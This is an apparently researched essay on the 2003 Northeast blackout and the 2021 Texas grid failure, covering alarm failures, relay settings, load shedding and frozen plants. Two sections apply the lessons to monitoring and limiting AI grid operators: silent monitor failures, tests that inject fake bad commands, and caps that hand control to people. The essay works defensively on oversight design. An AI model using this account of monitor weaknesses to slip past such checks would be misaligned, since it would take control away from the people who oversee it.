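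MISO's other sources of information also had defects. Its alarms registered the breakers that opened on FirstEnergy's grid, but operators had to look up which line each breaker belonged to, and they missed the openings. A separate tool for watching key groups of lines took its outage data from a database that utilities did not have to update in real time, so it counted Harding-Chamberlin as still in service. NERC concluded in its own final report of July 2004 that this tool would have shown the danger by 15:10 if its data had been current. MISO discovered the loss of Harding-Chamberlin that evening.

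According to the task force's report, MISO's contingency analysis showed several hundred violations at around 15:00, some of them on FirstEnergy's grid. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the report, because the program could not run without a valid estimate. The engineer's short-lived solution at 15:08 may explain it. In any case, a list of several hundred violations would have been of little use to a busy operator.

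### Three lines and three trees

A power line's rating limits how far its wires sag, on the assumption that the space beneath them is clear. FirstEnergy had let trees grow into that space.

The Harding-Chamberlin line failed at 15:05 while carrying 44% of its rating. At that load it could not have sagged far, even in still air. Investigators found the burn-marked remains of a tree at least 42 feet tall beneath the wires, which were about 46 feet up. Parts of the tree were missing, so it may have been taller, and electricity can jump a gap of about four feet.

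The remaining lines picked up the lost power. The Hanna-Juniper line took the largest share. It hit a tree at 15:32, at 88% of its rating, in view of a tree-trimming crew three spans away. The Star-South Canton line went out of service at 15:41, at 93% of its emergency rating. It had already touched a tree at 14:27, when it was carrying less than 55% of that rating, and had reconnected automatically after the contact burned back the branches.

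These failures were both correlated and cascading. Overgrown trees were the common cause, and NERC judged it extremely unlikely that three such lines would fail at random so close together in calm weather. Each failure also shifted load onto the next line, making it heat up and sag lower. But none of the three exceeded its emergency rating, so a contingency analysis would have shown each of them staying in service. From 15:05 onwards, it could still have shown that losing Hanna-Juniper would overload another line, which was reason enough to act.

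FirstEnergy inspected its lines from the air twice a year and trimmed the trees along them on a five-year cycle. A consultant's study for the investigation found that this was normal for the industry, but that the normal practice was inadequate. None of the three lines had a known sustained outage from trees in 2001, 2002 or earlier in 2003, but this was another clean record that proved little about the risk.

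At 15:39 the diverted power began to overload the smaller 138-kilovolt lines around Akron, and sixteen of them eventually failed. At 16:05:57 the loss of Sammis-Star, a 345-kilovolt line from eastern Ohio, started the cascade that spread beyond the region. The task force calculated that disconnecting customers using 1,500 megawatts beforehand, more than a fifth of the peak load around Cleveland and Akron, would have prevented the blackout. Disconnecting 500 to 1,000 megawatts before 15:41 would probably have kept Sammis-Star in service. FirstEnergy had no automatic system for disconnecting customers, and its operators did not try to do it manually.

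### Warnings by telephone

People outside the control room had been phoning it for an hour and a half. American Electric Power (AEP), the neighbouring utility, owned the other end of the Star-South Canton line and saw it open and reclose.

| Time | Caller | Warning | Response at FirstEnergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:32 | AEP | Star-South Canton opened and reclosed at 14:27 | Saw nothing at its own end |
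| 15:19 | AEP | Relay data confirm the event | No alarms, so no problem |
| From 15:35 | Mansfield and Perry power plants | Voltage spikes | Suspected trouble on someone else's system |
| 15:36 | MISO | A line will overload if Hanna-Juniper fails (it had failed four minutes earlier) | Took no corrective action |
| 15:45 | Tree-trimming crew | A tree has touched a line | Screen showed power flowing on the line the crew named |
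| 15:45 | AEP | Star-South Canton is out | Checked the breakers and agreed |
| 15:56 | PJM | Sammis-Star is over its emergency limit | Could not confirm it, and supposed that AEP had lost equipment |

Some of the warnings were flawed. The trimming crew had seen the contact on Hanna-Juniper but named a different line nearby, so a true report looked false when the operator checked it. PJM and FirstEnergy also used different emergency limits for Sammis-Star. PJM's was 1,076 megavolt-amperes (a measure of total load on the line) and FirstEnergy's was 1,310. A flow of 1,200 would have been 112% of PJM's limit but 92% of FirstEnergy's, so the two companies could have disagreed about whether there was an emergency.

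The callers had doubts too. A minute after its second call, AEP dismissed its own relay data as a "fluke" and looked for an equipment fault. At 15:35 it asked PJM to arrange a 350-megawatt cut in power trades to relieve Star-South Canton. Such cuts usually take 30 to 60 minutes, and this one would barely have helped because most of the line's power was going to local customers.

Nobody at FirstEnergy combined the reports. The operator responsible for voltage sat across the hall from the transmission operators, and each desk kept its own handwritten log. The control room had no map board showing which lines were in service. Its operators had learned on the job and never practised for an emergency on a simulator. One desk's log dates the loss of alarms to 14:14 and another's to 15:45, although the operators may have written these entries later.

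### Who was at fault

The task force traced the causes to those who had the duty to anticipate the problem, and sorted them into four groups. FirstEnergy and its regional reliability council did not understand how weak the system around Cleveland was, especially its voltage. FirstEnergy's operators did not recognise that conditions were getting worse. The company failed to control tree growth near its power lines. The reliability coordinators, MISO and PJM, did not give effective help as events unfolded.

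NERC was blunter and refused to count events such as "the alarm processor failed" as causes. It wrote that blaming a tree "serves no useful purpose", and held responsible the people and organisations whose decisions had left the tree standing and the alarm program unsupervised. Under NERC's stricter test, each cause had to be necessary for the blackout and all of them together sufficient. The weak voltage around Cleveland failed this test, so NERC listed it as a serious deficiency but not a cause of this blackout. That classification seems right as history, but a planner should side with the task force, because the weak voltage could have caused a different blackout the same afternoon.

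The companies objected, and FirstEnergy's chairman, H. Peter Burg, told a congressional hearing that the system "was still stable" after the line failures near Cleveland, according to AP's *Blackout was beyond control of operators, FirstEnergy says*. The claim is defensible in a narrow sense, because power flows settled after each loss. But the rules required a grid that could survive the next loss, and according to the task force, FirstEnergy's had stopped meeting that requirement at 15:05.

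GE Energy (2004) denied that its software had caused the blackout and argued that operators still "had access to the accurate information". The second claim is largely true. The alarms had failed, but the system generally kept collecting valid measurements and sent them to MISO and AEP throughout. An operator who had checked the right screen could have found the open breakers on Harding-Chamberlin, but operators had no reason to search dozens of displays while they believed the alarms were working.

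### Checking the monitor of an AI operator

An AI operator that reports only problems produces the same output when all is well as when its reporting has crashed, so the reporting needs its own health check. FirstEnergy had no such check on its alarms, and NERC put this first on its list of causes. NERC's *Reliability Coordinator Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities* now requires reliability coordinators to have a monitor that notifies operators when the alarm processor fails. NERC (2016) proposed the same requirement for transmission operators and traced the need for both rules to the 2003 investigation. Federal regulators approved the coordinators' rule thirteen years after the blackout.

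At 15:08, a test showed that the alarm program was running, but the alarms still did not work. A better test feeds in a false event, such as the opening of a breaker that does not exist, and confirms that the alarm reaches a person's screen. For an AI operator, engineers could insert a known bad command into the stream that its monitor reviews, with no connection to real equipment, and check whether anyone receives a warning. They would not need to know how the monitor might fail, so the test would work even against a bug that had not appeared in three million hours of operation.

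A lack of alarms can itself be evidence that an alarm system has failed. NERC noted that on a typical day scores of routine alarms would have printed during the hour and a half before the operators became suspicious. If 60 alarms normally arrive at random over 90 minutes, the chance of none in a given 15 minutes is *e*^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. Real alarms come in clusters, so the true chance is higher, but by 14:30 the silence was already much stronger evidence that the alarm program was broken than that the grid was healthy. Tom Kropp of the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, told The Register that people should be suspicious of a system that behaves "abnormally well".

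A second observer is another safeguard, but it needs separate data. AEP's readings came from its own equipment at the far end of a shared line. MISO was less independent because much of what it knew about FirstEnergy came from FirstEnergy's own system. Similarly, a second AI model that reads the same measurements as the first might catch an error of judgement but not a false reading.

But FirstEnergy had several outside observers, and its operators did not believe them, which counts against any plan that simply adds another observer. The operators were weighing a neighbour's report against their own alarm system, which they had no reason to think had failed. NERC concluded that they would have been more receptive if they had known about the failure, which suggests that the health check has to come first. The observer also needs a rule for what happens when it and the operators disagree.

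When AEP first called, at 14:32, Star-South Canton was already back in service, so checking the breakers would have shown nothing wrong. But FirstEnergy's log had no entry for the event AEP had recorded. A rule to test the alarms whenever an outsider reports an event missing from the log would have exposed the failure half an hour before Harding-Chamberlin was lost, when a cold reboot was still a reasonable risk. An AI operator should lose its authority to switch equipment after the same kind of mismatch, until someone has tested the monitor. False reports would sometimes suspend it needlessly, but relays would still clear faults and people could still operate the grid.

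## How the 2003 blackout spread and where it stopped

At 16:05:57 the Sammis-Star line in eastern Ohio disconnected. Contact with trees had caused the three earlier 345-kilovolt failures, but this line had no fault. NERC found that it was carrying 2,850 amperes, 130% of FirstEnergy's emergency rating, and that its protective relay disconnected it as if there were a short circuit further along the grid. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, and the blackout stretched from Michigan to New York City.

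### How heavy load can resemble a fault

The most common relay on transmission lines is the distance relay. It divides the voltage at its end of the line by the current, which gives the apparent impedance in ohms:

$$Z = \frac{V}{I}$$

During a short circuit, the ratio of voltage to current indicates how far away the fault is, because each mile of wire adds about the same impedance. On a line with 0.6 ohms per mile, a fault 20 miles away gives a ratio of 12 ohms. In normal service the ratio is much higher, because the current also passes through customers' equipment. Engineers therefore set the relay to open the line's breakers when the ratio falls below a limit.

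Each relay has three limits, called zones. Zone 1 covers the nearest 80% of the line and acts without delay. Zone 2 reaches slightly past the far end and waits briefly so the relay there can act first. Zone 3 reaches well beyond the line and waits one to two seconds, as a backup in case a breaker elsewhere fails to clear a fault. On Sammis-Star, engineers had set zone 3 to detect a fault on the far side of a transformer at the Star substation.

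A relay that reaches so far needs a high limit in ohms, and heavy load can push the ratio of voltage to current below it. On a 345-kilovolt line, the normal voltage between each wire and the ground is about 199 kilovolts. At FirstEnergy's emergency rating for Sammis-Star, 2,193 amperes, the ratio would be about 91 ohms. At 2,850 amperes and 90% of normal voltage, it would be about 63 ohms. The relay's time delay did not keep the line in service, because the overload outlasted it. The relay worked as designed. The line stayed out of service because lines do not reconnect automatically after a backup relay opens them.

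A similar cascade occurred in November 1965, when a backup relay in Ontario disconnected one of five lines to the Toronto area because the line's load had passed the relay's setting of 375 megawatts. The operators did not know about the setting. The other four lines disconnected within 2.5 seconds, and the resulting blackout affected 30 million people.

### From Ohio to New York

| Time | What disconnected | What followed |
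|---|---|---|
| 16:05:57 | Sammis-Star | Power for northern Ohio shifted to lines further west |
| 16:09:06 | East Lima-Fostoria Central, in western Ohio | Flow from Michigan into Ohio jumped from 200 to 2,300 MW |
| 16:10:36 to 16:10:38 | Lines across Michigan | Detroit lost its links to the west |
| 16:10:38.6 | Cleveland's last 345-kilovolt link to Pennsylvania | Up to 3,700 MW surged through Ontario into Michigan |
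| 16:10:39 to 16:10:45 | Lines from New York to Pennsylvania and New Jersey | The Northeast and most of Ontario became one large island |
| 16:10:46 to 16:12 | Lines inside that island | It broke into smaller islands, and most of the area went dark |

For the first few minutes, the grid settled after each loss. Once Cleveland lost its link to Pennsylvania, groups of generators around Lake Erie began to fall out of step, and power swung back and forth between them. The flow across the Ontario-Michigan border reversed within about a second, a change of 5,800 megawatts. NERC noted that most of the cascade's events happened in its final 12 seconds, far too fast for control room operators to respond.

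After the Sammis-Star line disconnected, another thirteen important lines were disconnected by zone 3 relays, or by zone 2 relays that engineers had set to reach as far as zone 3 relays. Some of the relays in Michigan had no intentional delay. The task force found in simulations that the lines linking Detroit to the west and north were not overloaded before they disconnected. After the blackout, the utility Consumers Power reduced the limit on some of these relays from 88 ohms to 55.

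The relays had settings that shared a weakness, and the task force called them the "common mode of failure" that sped the cascade's spread. A planner might have treated the relays as independent because they were in different substations and belonged to different companies.

The task force estimated that without these relays, each line might have stayed in service for as long as 20 to 30 minutes before it sagged into something. A smaller line near Canton had lasted 20 minutes at 160% to 180% of its normal rating. FirstEnergy's operators probably would not have used the extra time, since they had already let an hour pass. Operators in neighbouring areas might have used it, and an automatic scheme would have needed only seconds. The task force concluded that the relays greatly expanded and accelerated the blackout, though they did not cause it.

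### Why the blackout stopped

Disturbances on a grid weaken with distance. Far enough from Lake Erie, the swings in voltage and current were too small to trigger relays. Dense high-voltage networks also absorbed the swings, because many strong lines shared each surge. The cascade passed through the parts of Ohio and Michigan with the fewest lines and did not penetrate AEP's 765-kilovolt network or the 500-kilovolt network of PJM, the coordinator for the mid-Atlantic states.

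Preparation also helped. Operators in PJM, New York and New England expected high demand that afternoon, so they had already raised voltages and kept more voltage support ready. Some lines in the path of the surge stayed in service because their voltage held up, which kept the ratio of voltage to current that their distance relays measured from falling low enough to disconnect them.

The cascade ended when the Northeast separated from the rest of the eastern grid. Two of the first lines to open between Pennsylvania and New York were 177 and 207 miles long. Even the zone 1 limit is high on lines that long, so the surge tripped their relays immediately. The ties between New York and Ontario are only about two miles long and were much less likely to disconnect. The boundary of the blackout therefore depended largely on line lengths and relay settings that engineers had chosen for other reasons.

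This separation protected the south and west but worsened the shortage in the Northeast, which lost about 3,700 megawatts of generation that had been supplying it. That power was now surplus in the south and west, where the frequency rose to 60.3 hertz.

### Islands that survived and islands that collapsed

| Island | Supply and demand at separation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Most of New England and the Maritime provinces | Close to balance; New England had been exporting about 600 MW to New York | Survived |
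| Western New York | Large hydro plants and a link to Québec | Survived with about half its load |
| Eastern New York, including New York City | Had been importing power | Collapsed, except for a pocket around Albany |
| Most of Ontario | Lost 2,300 MW of hydro power while still supplying Michigan and Ohio | Collapsed |
| Cleveland | Little generation left | Collapsed |

New England survived mainly because it had enough generation when it separated. Its automatic devices also cut about 1,100 megawatts of load. But much of the industrial load came back automatically, and voltages fell again. Operators started every fast-starting generator by 16:16 and had manually cut about 500 megawatts more by 16:40.

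Ontario's collapse shows how much the location of a boundary matters. At 16:10:50, Ontario's relays opened lines west of Niagara Falls and the St. Lawrence. This left two groups of the province's hydro plants, with 2,300 megawatts, connected to western New York, where excess power soon pushed the frequency to 63.4 hertz. The rest of Ontario was short of power but kept supplying 2,500 megawatts to Michigan and Ohio. Together, those amounts equal the 4,800 megawatts that Ontario cut from its customers in its second round of load shedding. By the time the last ties to Michigan opened at 16:11:57, Ontario's frequency had fallen to 56 hertz, and its grid shut down one second later. The boundary had separated surplus generation from the area that needed it, though a better one might not have saved Ontario amid such violent swings.

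The blackout missed almost all of Québec because the province connects to its neighbours mainly through direct-current links, which do not transmit frequency swings. But these links also do not provide instant support when Québec loses a generator.

### The arithmetic of an island

The formula for a whole grid's falling frequency also applies to an island. With a deficit of 5%, a nominal frequency of 60 hertz and an inertia constant *H* of 5 seconds, it gives:

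$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\frac{\Delta P}{S}\cdot\frac{f_0}{2H} = -0.05\times\frac{60}{2\times 5} = -0.3\ \text{Hz per second}$$

In 2003 automatic load shedding generally began at 59.3 hertz, and generators disconnected at about 57.5 hertz to prevent damage. The table shows how long an island with an *H* of 5 seconds would take to reach each frequency without any response.

| Deficit | Fall per second | Time to 59.3 Hz | Time to 57.5 Hz |
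|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3 Hz | 2.3 seconds | 8.3 seconds |
| 20% | 1.2 Hz | 0.6 seconds | 2.1 seconds |
| 33% | 2.0 Hz | 0.35 seconds | 1.25 seconds |

Detroit's frequency fell by 2 hertz per second. If its inertia constant, *H*, was about 5 seconds, the city was short of roughly a third of its power.

Under-frequency load shedding stops the fall in frequency by disconnecting blocks of customers in steps. Suppose an island has a 20% deficit, and relays cut off 10% of the load at 59.3 hertz and another 10% at 58.9. The relays and breakers take 0.2 seconds at each step, during which the frequency keeps falling. By the time the first block is off, the frequency is 59.06 hertz and falling half as fast. When the second block is off, at 58.78 hertz, supply matches demand and the frequency stops falling. Reserve generators can then bring it back to normal. The relays need no information from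 outside the island because every substation can measure the frequency locally.

If a power plant supplying 5% of the island's needs has protection that disconnects it at 59.0 hertz, it shuts down between the two steps. Its loss cancels half the benefit of the second step, leaving a deficit of 5%, and the frequency keeps falling until a third step disconnects more customers.

In 2003, utilities across the region automatically shed roughly 25,000 megawatts of load, and Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, dropped over 40% of its load. But many generators had already shut down or shut down during the load shedding. Some had undervoltage relays set at 90% of normal voltage or higher, although the task force saw no need for a setting above 80%. Because voltage was changing rapidly, each block of customers was also using less power than planners had assumed, so disconnecting it gave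 less relief. The task force judged that the swings would have made recovery unlikely even if load shedding had perfectly matched load to generation.

### The load shedding that Ohio lacked

Under-frequency load shedding could not have stopped the cascade where it began. Northern Ohio's frequency stayed near 60 hertz while the area was still connected to the rest of the eastern grid, however badly its own lines were overloaded, but its voltage fell. Under-voltage load shedding responds to low voltage, typically by disconnecting blocks of customers after the local voltage has stayed below about 89% to 92% of normal for several seconds. It was optional in 2003, and the Cleveland-Akron area had none.

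NERC concluded that there was a "high probability" that such a scheme could have confined the outage to Cleveland and Akron. The task force wrote only that it "might have prevented" the blackout. This more cautious wording is easier to defend, because the result would have depended on the settings of a scheme that nobody had designed. The task force put the necessary cut at 1,500 megawatts. NERC put it at 2,000 megawatts after the Star-South Canton line failed and 2,500 after an Akron substation lost its lines at 15:59.

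The timing supports the case for automation. According to NERC, voltage at the Star substation fell below 90% only after Star-South Canton went out of service for good at about 15:42. If voltages at customers' substations fell in the same way, relays, which would not have needed the failed alarms, could have begun to cut load more than 20 minutes before the wider cascade.

### Planned islands and black start

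Accidental boundaries worked badly for Ontario, so it seems natural to choose boundaries in advance. Engineers look for an area where generation roughly matches demand and only a few lines cross the boundary. They then install relays to open those lines on a definite signal, and equipment to reconnect the isolated area later.

The task force concluded that such schemes would not have protected one region from another on 14 August. Separation can itself start damaging swings, and investigators found no event or symptom that could have triggered a scheme in time. New Brunswick had an existing scheme to shut down generators if its line to New England failed, but the surge set it off by mistake and disconnected 380 megawatts while the line was still in service.

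To rejoin the grid without damage, a surviving island must have nearly the same frequency as the grid, and their voltage waves must line up. Toledo separated from Cleveland during the cascade and then reconnected automatically once a line to the south was back within its limits, which restored most of the city's load. In Michigan, another line reconnected within a second with the two sides 70 degrees out of step, because it had no device to check their alignment. Investigators found no evidence of damage to nearby generators.

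An area that has lost all power needs a black start. A large power plant needs electricity for its pumps, fans and controls before it can produce any, so operators begin with generators that can start alone, often hydro plants or small turbines with batteries or diesel engines. They use these to energise a line to a larger plant, start that plant, and reconnect customers in small blocks. On an island with 500 megawatts of running generators and an *H* of 5 seconds, reconnecting 50 megawatts at once makes the frequency fall by 0.6 hertz per second. Operators have to wait for the generators to catch up before adding the next block.

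Restoring power in New York and Ontario was easier in 2003 because the surviving island in western New York still served about 5,700 megawatts and became the base for restoration. NERC also credited power from neighbouring systems with speeding the recovery, but parts of the United States had no electricity for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. NERC noted that utilities often develop black-start plans from simulations, because a realistic test could disturb the live grid or cut off customers. Texas nearly needed its plan in 2021, when several of its black-start plants were also having trouble.

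### New rules for relays and load shedding

NERC's first response was to have owners check every zone 3 relay on lines of 230 kilovolts and above. Its investigators recommended that such a relay should not operate at or below 150% of the line's emergency rating, even if the voltage had fallen to 85% of normal. For Sammis-Star this gives a limit of

$$Z = \frac{0.85 \times 199{,}000}{1.5 \times 2{,}193} \approx 51\ \text{ohms}$$

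A relay with this limit would not have operated at a ratio of 63 ohms. The comparison is rough because it assumes a value for the voltage at the relay and ignores the timing difference between the voltage and current waves, which also affects when a relay operates. The limit also depends on which rating is correct. With the lower emergency rating that PJM used for the same line, the limit would be about 63 ohms, leaving no margin.

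These recommendations led to NERC's relay loadability standard, PRC-023. FERC (2020) described its purpose as ensuring that relays detect all faults but do not operate under load when there is no fault. FERC approved the first version in March 2010, more than six years after the blackout. The standard's first criterion closely follows the 150% test.

PRC-006, the standard for under-frequency load shedding, requires planners to identify areas that could become islands and design a programme that can stop the fall in frequency when generation is up to 25% short of demand. They must repeat the assessment at least every five years, and their simulations must include generators that would disconnect too early. A related standard, PRC-024, restricts how early generators' own protection may disconnect them. Together, the two standards address the poor coordination that investigators found in 2003.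 But if Detroit really was short of a third of its power, a programme that only just met PRC-006 could still have failed there.

### Choosing boundaries for AI operators

An under-voltage relay in Cleveland would have disconnected customers when the voltage fell too low, without waiting for FirstEnergy's operators to decide that there was an emergency. Utilities could restrict an AI operator in the same way. Before the AI went into service, engineers would divide the grid into areas and decide, for instance, how many breakers it could open in each area within ten minutes. A simple controller at each substation would count the AI's commands, block any beyond the limit and transfer control to a person, all without the AI's approval. The AI could not change the limit.

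Preset separation failed in 2003, which is a reason to keep these areas small and their triggers local. A single switch that isolates every AI operator in a region may have no reliable signal until the damage has spread. Each area also needs people and equipment that can run it without the AI. Otherwise, isolating the area could cause the outage the boundary was meant to prevent.

A badly chosen limit could spread the failure, as zone 3 did. Suppose ten copies of an AI operator each handle 100 jobs a minute, and a safeguard suspends any copy that exceeds 120 because a high rate might mean the program is out of control. If one copy fails, the other nine take over its work and handle about 111 jobs each. If a second fails, the remaining eight face 125 each, and the safeguard, working as designed, suspends them all. Engineers could avoid this by choosing a measurement that separates a faulty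 copy from a busy one, such as the share of its commands that conflict with readings from the substation. They should also test the limit with several copies already out of service.

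## Texas, February 2021: many power plants failing from one cause

In February 2021, cold weather disabled power plants across Texas within days, whereas the 2003 blackout began with a few power lines in northern Ohio. Many of the Texas plants had nothing in common except the weather and their fuel. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, cut off customers for nearly three days to prevent a total blackout. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died during the storm, most from causes connected to the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

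The main account, FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), also covers the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid to the north, and the southern part of MISO, so its regional figures are easy to mistake for Texas figures. Across all three areas, 1,045 generating units had 4,124 outages, reductions in output or failed starts between 8 and 20 February. In Texas alone, an average of 34,000 megawatts was out of service from 07:00 on 15 February to 13:00 on 17 February. That was nearly half the state's record winter demand of 69,871 megawatts, set on the evening of the 14th. ERCOT's orders to cut off customers peaked at 20,000 megawatts. The regional total of 23,418 megawatts adds SPP's peak of 2,718 and MISO's of 700, which came at different times.

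### A reserve margin of almost 50%

ERCOT had gone into the winter with plenty of spare capacity on paper. It expected 82,284 megawatts of supply and, after voluntary cuts by some customers, a peak demand of 54,935:

$$\frac{82{,}284-54{,}935}{54{,}935}=49.8\%$$

The reference level for Texas was 13.8%. ERCOT also studied harsher cases. In the worst one, extreme demand coincided with 13,953 megawatts of outages, a level ERCOT expected outages to exceed only 5% of the time, and Texas still had 1,352 megawatts to spare. Adding weak wind would have produced a shortage of 3,927 megawatts, but ERCOT did not include this combination. The actual outages were more than twice as large as in the worst case ERCOT studied. FERC and NERC estimated that demand would have reached 76,819 megawatts without the power cuts, 14% above ERCOT's extreme forecast.

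A margin of this size is ample if plants fail independently. Suppose the fleet had consisted of 165 plants of 500 megawatts, each out 10% of the time regardless of the others. On average 8,250 megawatts would be out, close to the 8,616 that ERCOT treated as typical, with a standard deviation of

$$500\sqrt{165\times 0.1\times 0.9}\approx 1{,}930\ \text{MW}$$

Frozen plants had forced ERCOT to shed load in 2011, so by 2021 it had good evidence that its plants did not fail independently. If plants did fail independently, an outage of 34,000 megawatts would be more than 13 standard deviations above the average, and nobody would expect to see one in the lifetime of the universe.

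### What froze

Owners of northern power plants usually put boilers and turbines inside buildings. In the South, many leave them in the open so that heat can escape in summer.

The parts that froze were often small. A sensing line is a water-filled tube that transmits pressure to an instrument. If the water freezes, the instrument gives a false reading, and the plant's controls may shut the plant down. One Texas coal unit stopped while producing 577 megawatts because frozen sensing lines caused a false reading of too much water in its steam drum. In MISO's area, six inches of tubing without insulation or heating froze and stopped a pump, and an 899-megawatt gas unit lost 238 megawatts of output and later the rest. Ice on the blades stopped wind turbines. Turbine owners in Texas had typically not bought the manufacturers' cold-weather packages.

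Freezing caused 44% of the 4,124 failures across the region and about 48% of those in Texas. Fuel problems, mostly with gas, caused another 31% across the region. Mechanical and electrical faults accounted for 21% and also became more common as the temperature fell.

FERC (2021) announced that protecting four types of component could have reduced outages in Texas by 67%. When FERC and NERC presented the report, they specified that this figure applies only to freeze-related losses. Even with those components protected, plants without gas would have stood idle.

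The temperature limits that owners had declared were a poor guide to which plants would fail. Across the region, 81% of freeze-related outages happened at temperatures above the unit's stated design limit, which the plant was supposed to withstand. A planner who expected to lose only the plants where the forecast was colder than the declared limit would have missed most of these outages. One likely reason the plants failed is that wind removes heat faster and freezing rain adds ice. FERC and NERC recommended that owners allow for both.

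### The loop between gas and electricity

Gas-fired plants made up 52% of installed capacity in Texas, and the cold also cut their fuel supply. Gas wells bring up water, which can freeze in the equipment at the wellhead. Some producers shut wells in advance to protect them, and icy roads kept crews from removing the water at others. At its lowest, Texas gas production was 70% below January's average. Only 29% of the units across the region that had fuel problems had firm contracts for both the gas and the pipeline space.

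Gas production and processing also need electricity. When ERCOT ordered load shedding, utilities disconnected circuits that supplied some gas facilities. This reduced the fuel for power plants and worsened the original shortage. Utilities exempt critical customers such as hospitals, but most of the gas facilities that investigators surveyed were not exempt. Facilities had to apply for the exemption, and the Texas form excluded "field services", which may have deterred producers. ERCOT did not foresee the problem, since the utilities choose which circuits to cut.

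The cold was a common cause of failures and started the emergency. Load shedding then set off the loop, a cascade that made the emergency worse. Loss of power explains 21.5% of the decline in gas production, and an unknown part of that power loss came from storm damage to power lines. FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* noted that 60% of the gas units with fuel shortages had already had trouble by 14 February, before ERCOT cut off anyone's power.

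### Nine minutes on a timer

Shortly after midnight on 15 February, generators began to fail faster than ERCOT could replace them.

| Time | Event | Frequency | Total load shedding ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00:15 | ERCOT declares an energy emergency | 59.958 Hz | None |
| 01:20 | First order | 59.944 Hz | 1,000 MW |
| 01:26 | Frequency briefly recovers | 60.001 Hz | 1,000 MW |
| 01:45 | Second order | 59.820 Hz | 2,000 MW |
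| 01:50 | Third order | 59.496 Hz | 5,000 MW |
| 01:51 | Generators' timers start | Below 59.4 Hz | 5,000 MW |
| 01:54 | Lowest point | 59.304 Hz | 5,000 MW |
| 01:55 | Fourth order; frequency passes 59.4 Hz | 59.401 Hz | 8,500 MW |
| 02:00 | Fifth order | Rising | 10,500 MW |
| 02:02 | Frequency back to normal | Above 60 Hz | 10,500 MW |

ERCOT's rules allowed generators to disconnect after nine minutes at or below 59.4 hertz. The grid's frequency stayed below that level for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. If it had stayed there for another 4 minutes and 37 seconds, relays would have disconnected about 17,000 megawatts, more than a quarter of the generation still running.

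The automatic protection had a gap at this point. Relays that disconnect customers were set to act at 59.3 hertz, and the lowest recorded frequency was 59.304. They cut only 276 megawatts, probably because a few of them measured slightly lower values. If frequency had settled at 59.35 hertz, the relays would have done nothing while the generators' timers ran out. They would then have had to offset 17,000 megawatts of lost generation, but they could disconnect only 25% of the load, or about 15,000 megawatts. FERC and NERC recommended changing the settings so that load shedding starts before any such timer can expire.

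Manual load shedding closed the gap between supply and demand. The first two orders were too small because generators had lost more than 3,200 megawatts of output between 01:35 and 01:49. Frequency stopped falling at 01:54, before the fourth order, so the larger order at 01:50 probably did most to stop the fall. The later orders made up for seven more generators that failed or cut their output within minutes.

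People could do this because frequency fell slowly, by about 0.3 hertz between 01:44 and 01:49. In Detroit in 2003, the same drop took less than a fifth of a second.

### Why the outages did not rotate

Utilities plan to rotate manual load shedding so that each neighbourhood loses power only briefly before the outage moves to another. In Texas, many customers went without power for days.

At the peak, ERCOT ordered utilities to cut about 28% of the load. Utilities had to hold back another 25% for automatic load shedding, and they also exempted circuits with hospitals, police stations and other critical customers. If the exempt circuits carried 30% of the load, for example, only 45% could be rotated, and each of those circuits would be off 28/45 of the time, or about 15 hours a day. If they carried 47%, the remaining 28% would have to stay off continuously.

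Utilities ran so short of circuits to disconnect that they used some of those reserved for automatic load shedding, which weakened their protection against another sudden drop. Their plans had assumed much smaller cuts, and ERCOT had cancelled that winter's load-shedding drills because of the pandemic. Exempting gas facilities would keep the outages from cutting off power plants' fuel, but it would leave even fewer circuits to rotate, so FERC and NERC warned against exempting too many.

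### The plants meant for a restart

After a total blackout, ERCOT would have depended on 28 black-start units to restart the grid. At 01:45, as grid frequency was falling, six of them were out of service or limited, which removed 14% of the black-start capacity. Over the whole storm, 82% of the units had an outage, a reduction in output or a failed start.

All 28 plants that ERCOT had for restarting the grid used gas as their main fuel, though some could switch to another. If cold and a gas shortage had caused a blackout, ERCOT would therefore have had to restart the grid with plants exposed to the same two problems.

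### Help from outside

Texas can import at most 1,220 megawatts through its links to neighbouring grids, about 6% of the load it had to shed. As with Québec's links in 2003, frequency swings did not cross them, and the eastern grid's frequency stayed within its normal range while frequency in Texas fell to 59.3 hertz. SPP and MISO South had strong connections to areas further east, and their experience suggests that stronger connections could have helped Texas.

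| Area | Average generation out | Compared with peak demand that month | Most load shed for lack of power | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas (ERCOT) | 34,000 MW | 49% | 20,000 MW | Nearly three days |
| SPP | 20,000 MW | 46% | 2,718 MW | Just over four hours |
| MISO South | 14,500 MW | 48% | 700 MW | Under three hours |

The Texas, MISO and SPP grids all lost a similar share of their generation, but only Texas shed load for days. The difference came largely from imports. On 15 February, MISO imported nearly 13,000 megawatts, some of which went on to SPP. A larger reserve margin also helped SPP, which had started the winter with 59.1%.

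The imports overloaded transmission lines, and MISO had to cut off about 2,000 megawatts of customer demand at various times and places to relieve them. On the morning of 16 February, MISO lost a 345-kilovolt line minutes after identifying it as the line whose loss would be most dangerous. It then cut SPP's imports by about 4,300 megawatts, and SPP cut off customers and reduced its exports to Texas. FERC noted that if Texas had been able to import more, MISO and SPP would have received less.

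Isolation therefore protected the neighbours but left Texas almost alone with its shortage. The comparison with SPP supports building more links, provided that they lead to places with different weather, because a link to a neighbour in the same storm adds little when both are short of power.

### Ten years of warnings

An Arctic front in February 2011 had caused the same kinds of failure on a smaller scale. A joint report that August made 26 recommendations to the electricity industry. It advised plant owners to maintain insulation, heating and wind breaks, and to check what temperatures their plants could withstand. It also advised grid operators to get realistic forecasts of output before severe weather, and utilities to review which gas facilities needed protection from load shedding.

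ERCOT responded by holding yearly workshops and, with Texas RE, inspecting 75 to 80 of more than 700 generating units each year. In the cold spells before 2021, it recorded falling losses from frozen instruments, which seemed to show that voluntary measures worked.

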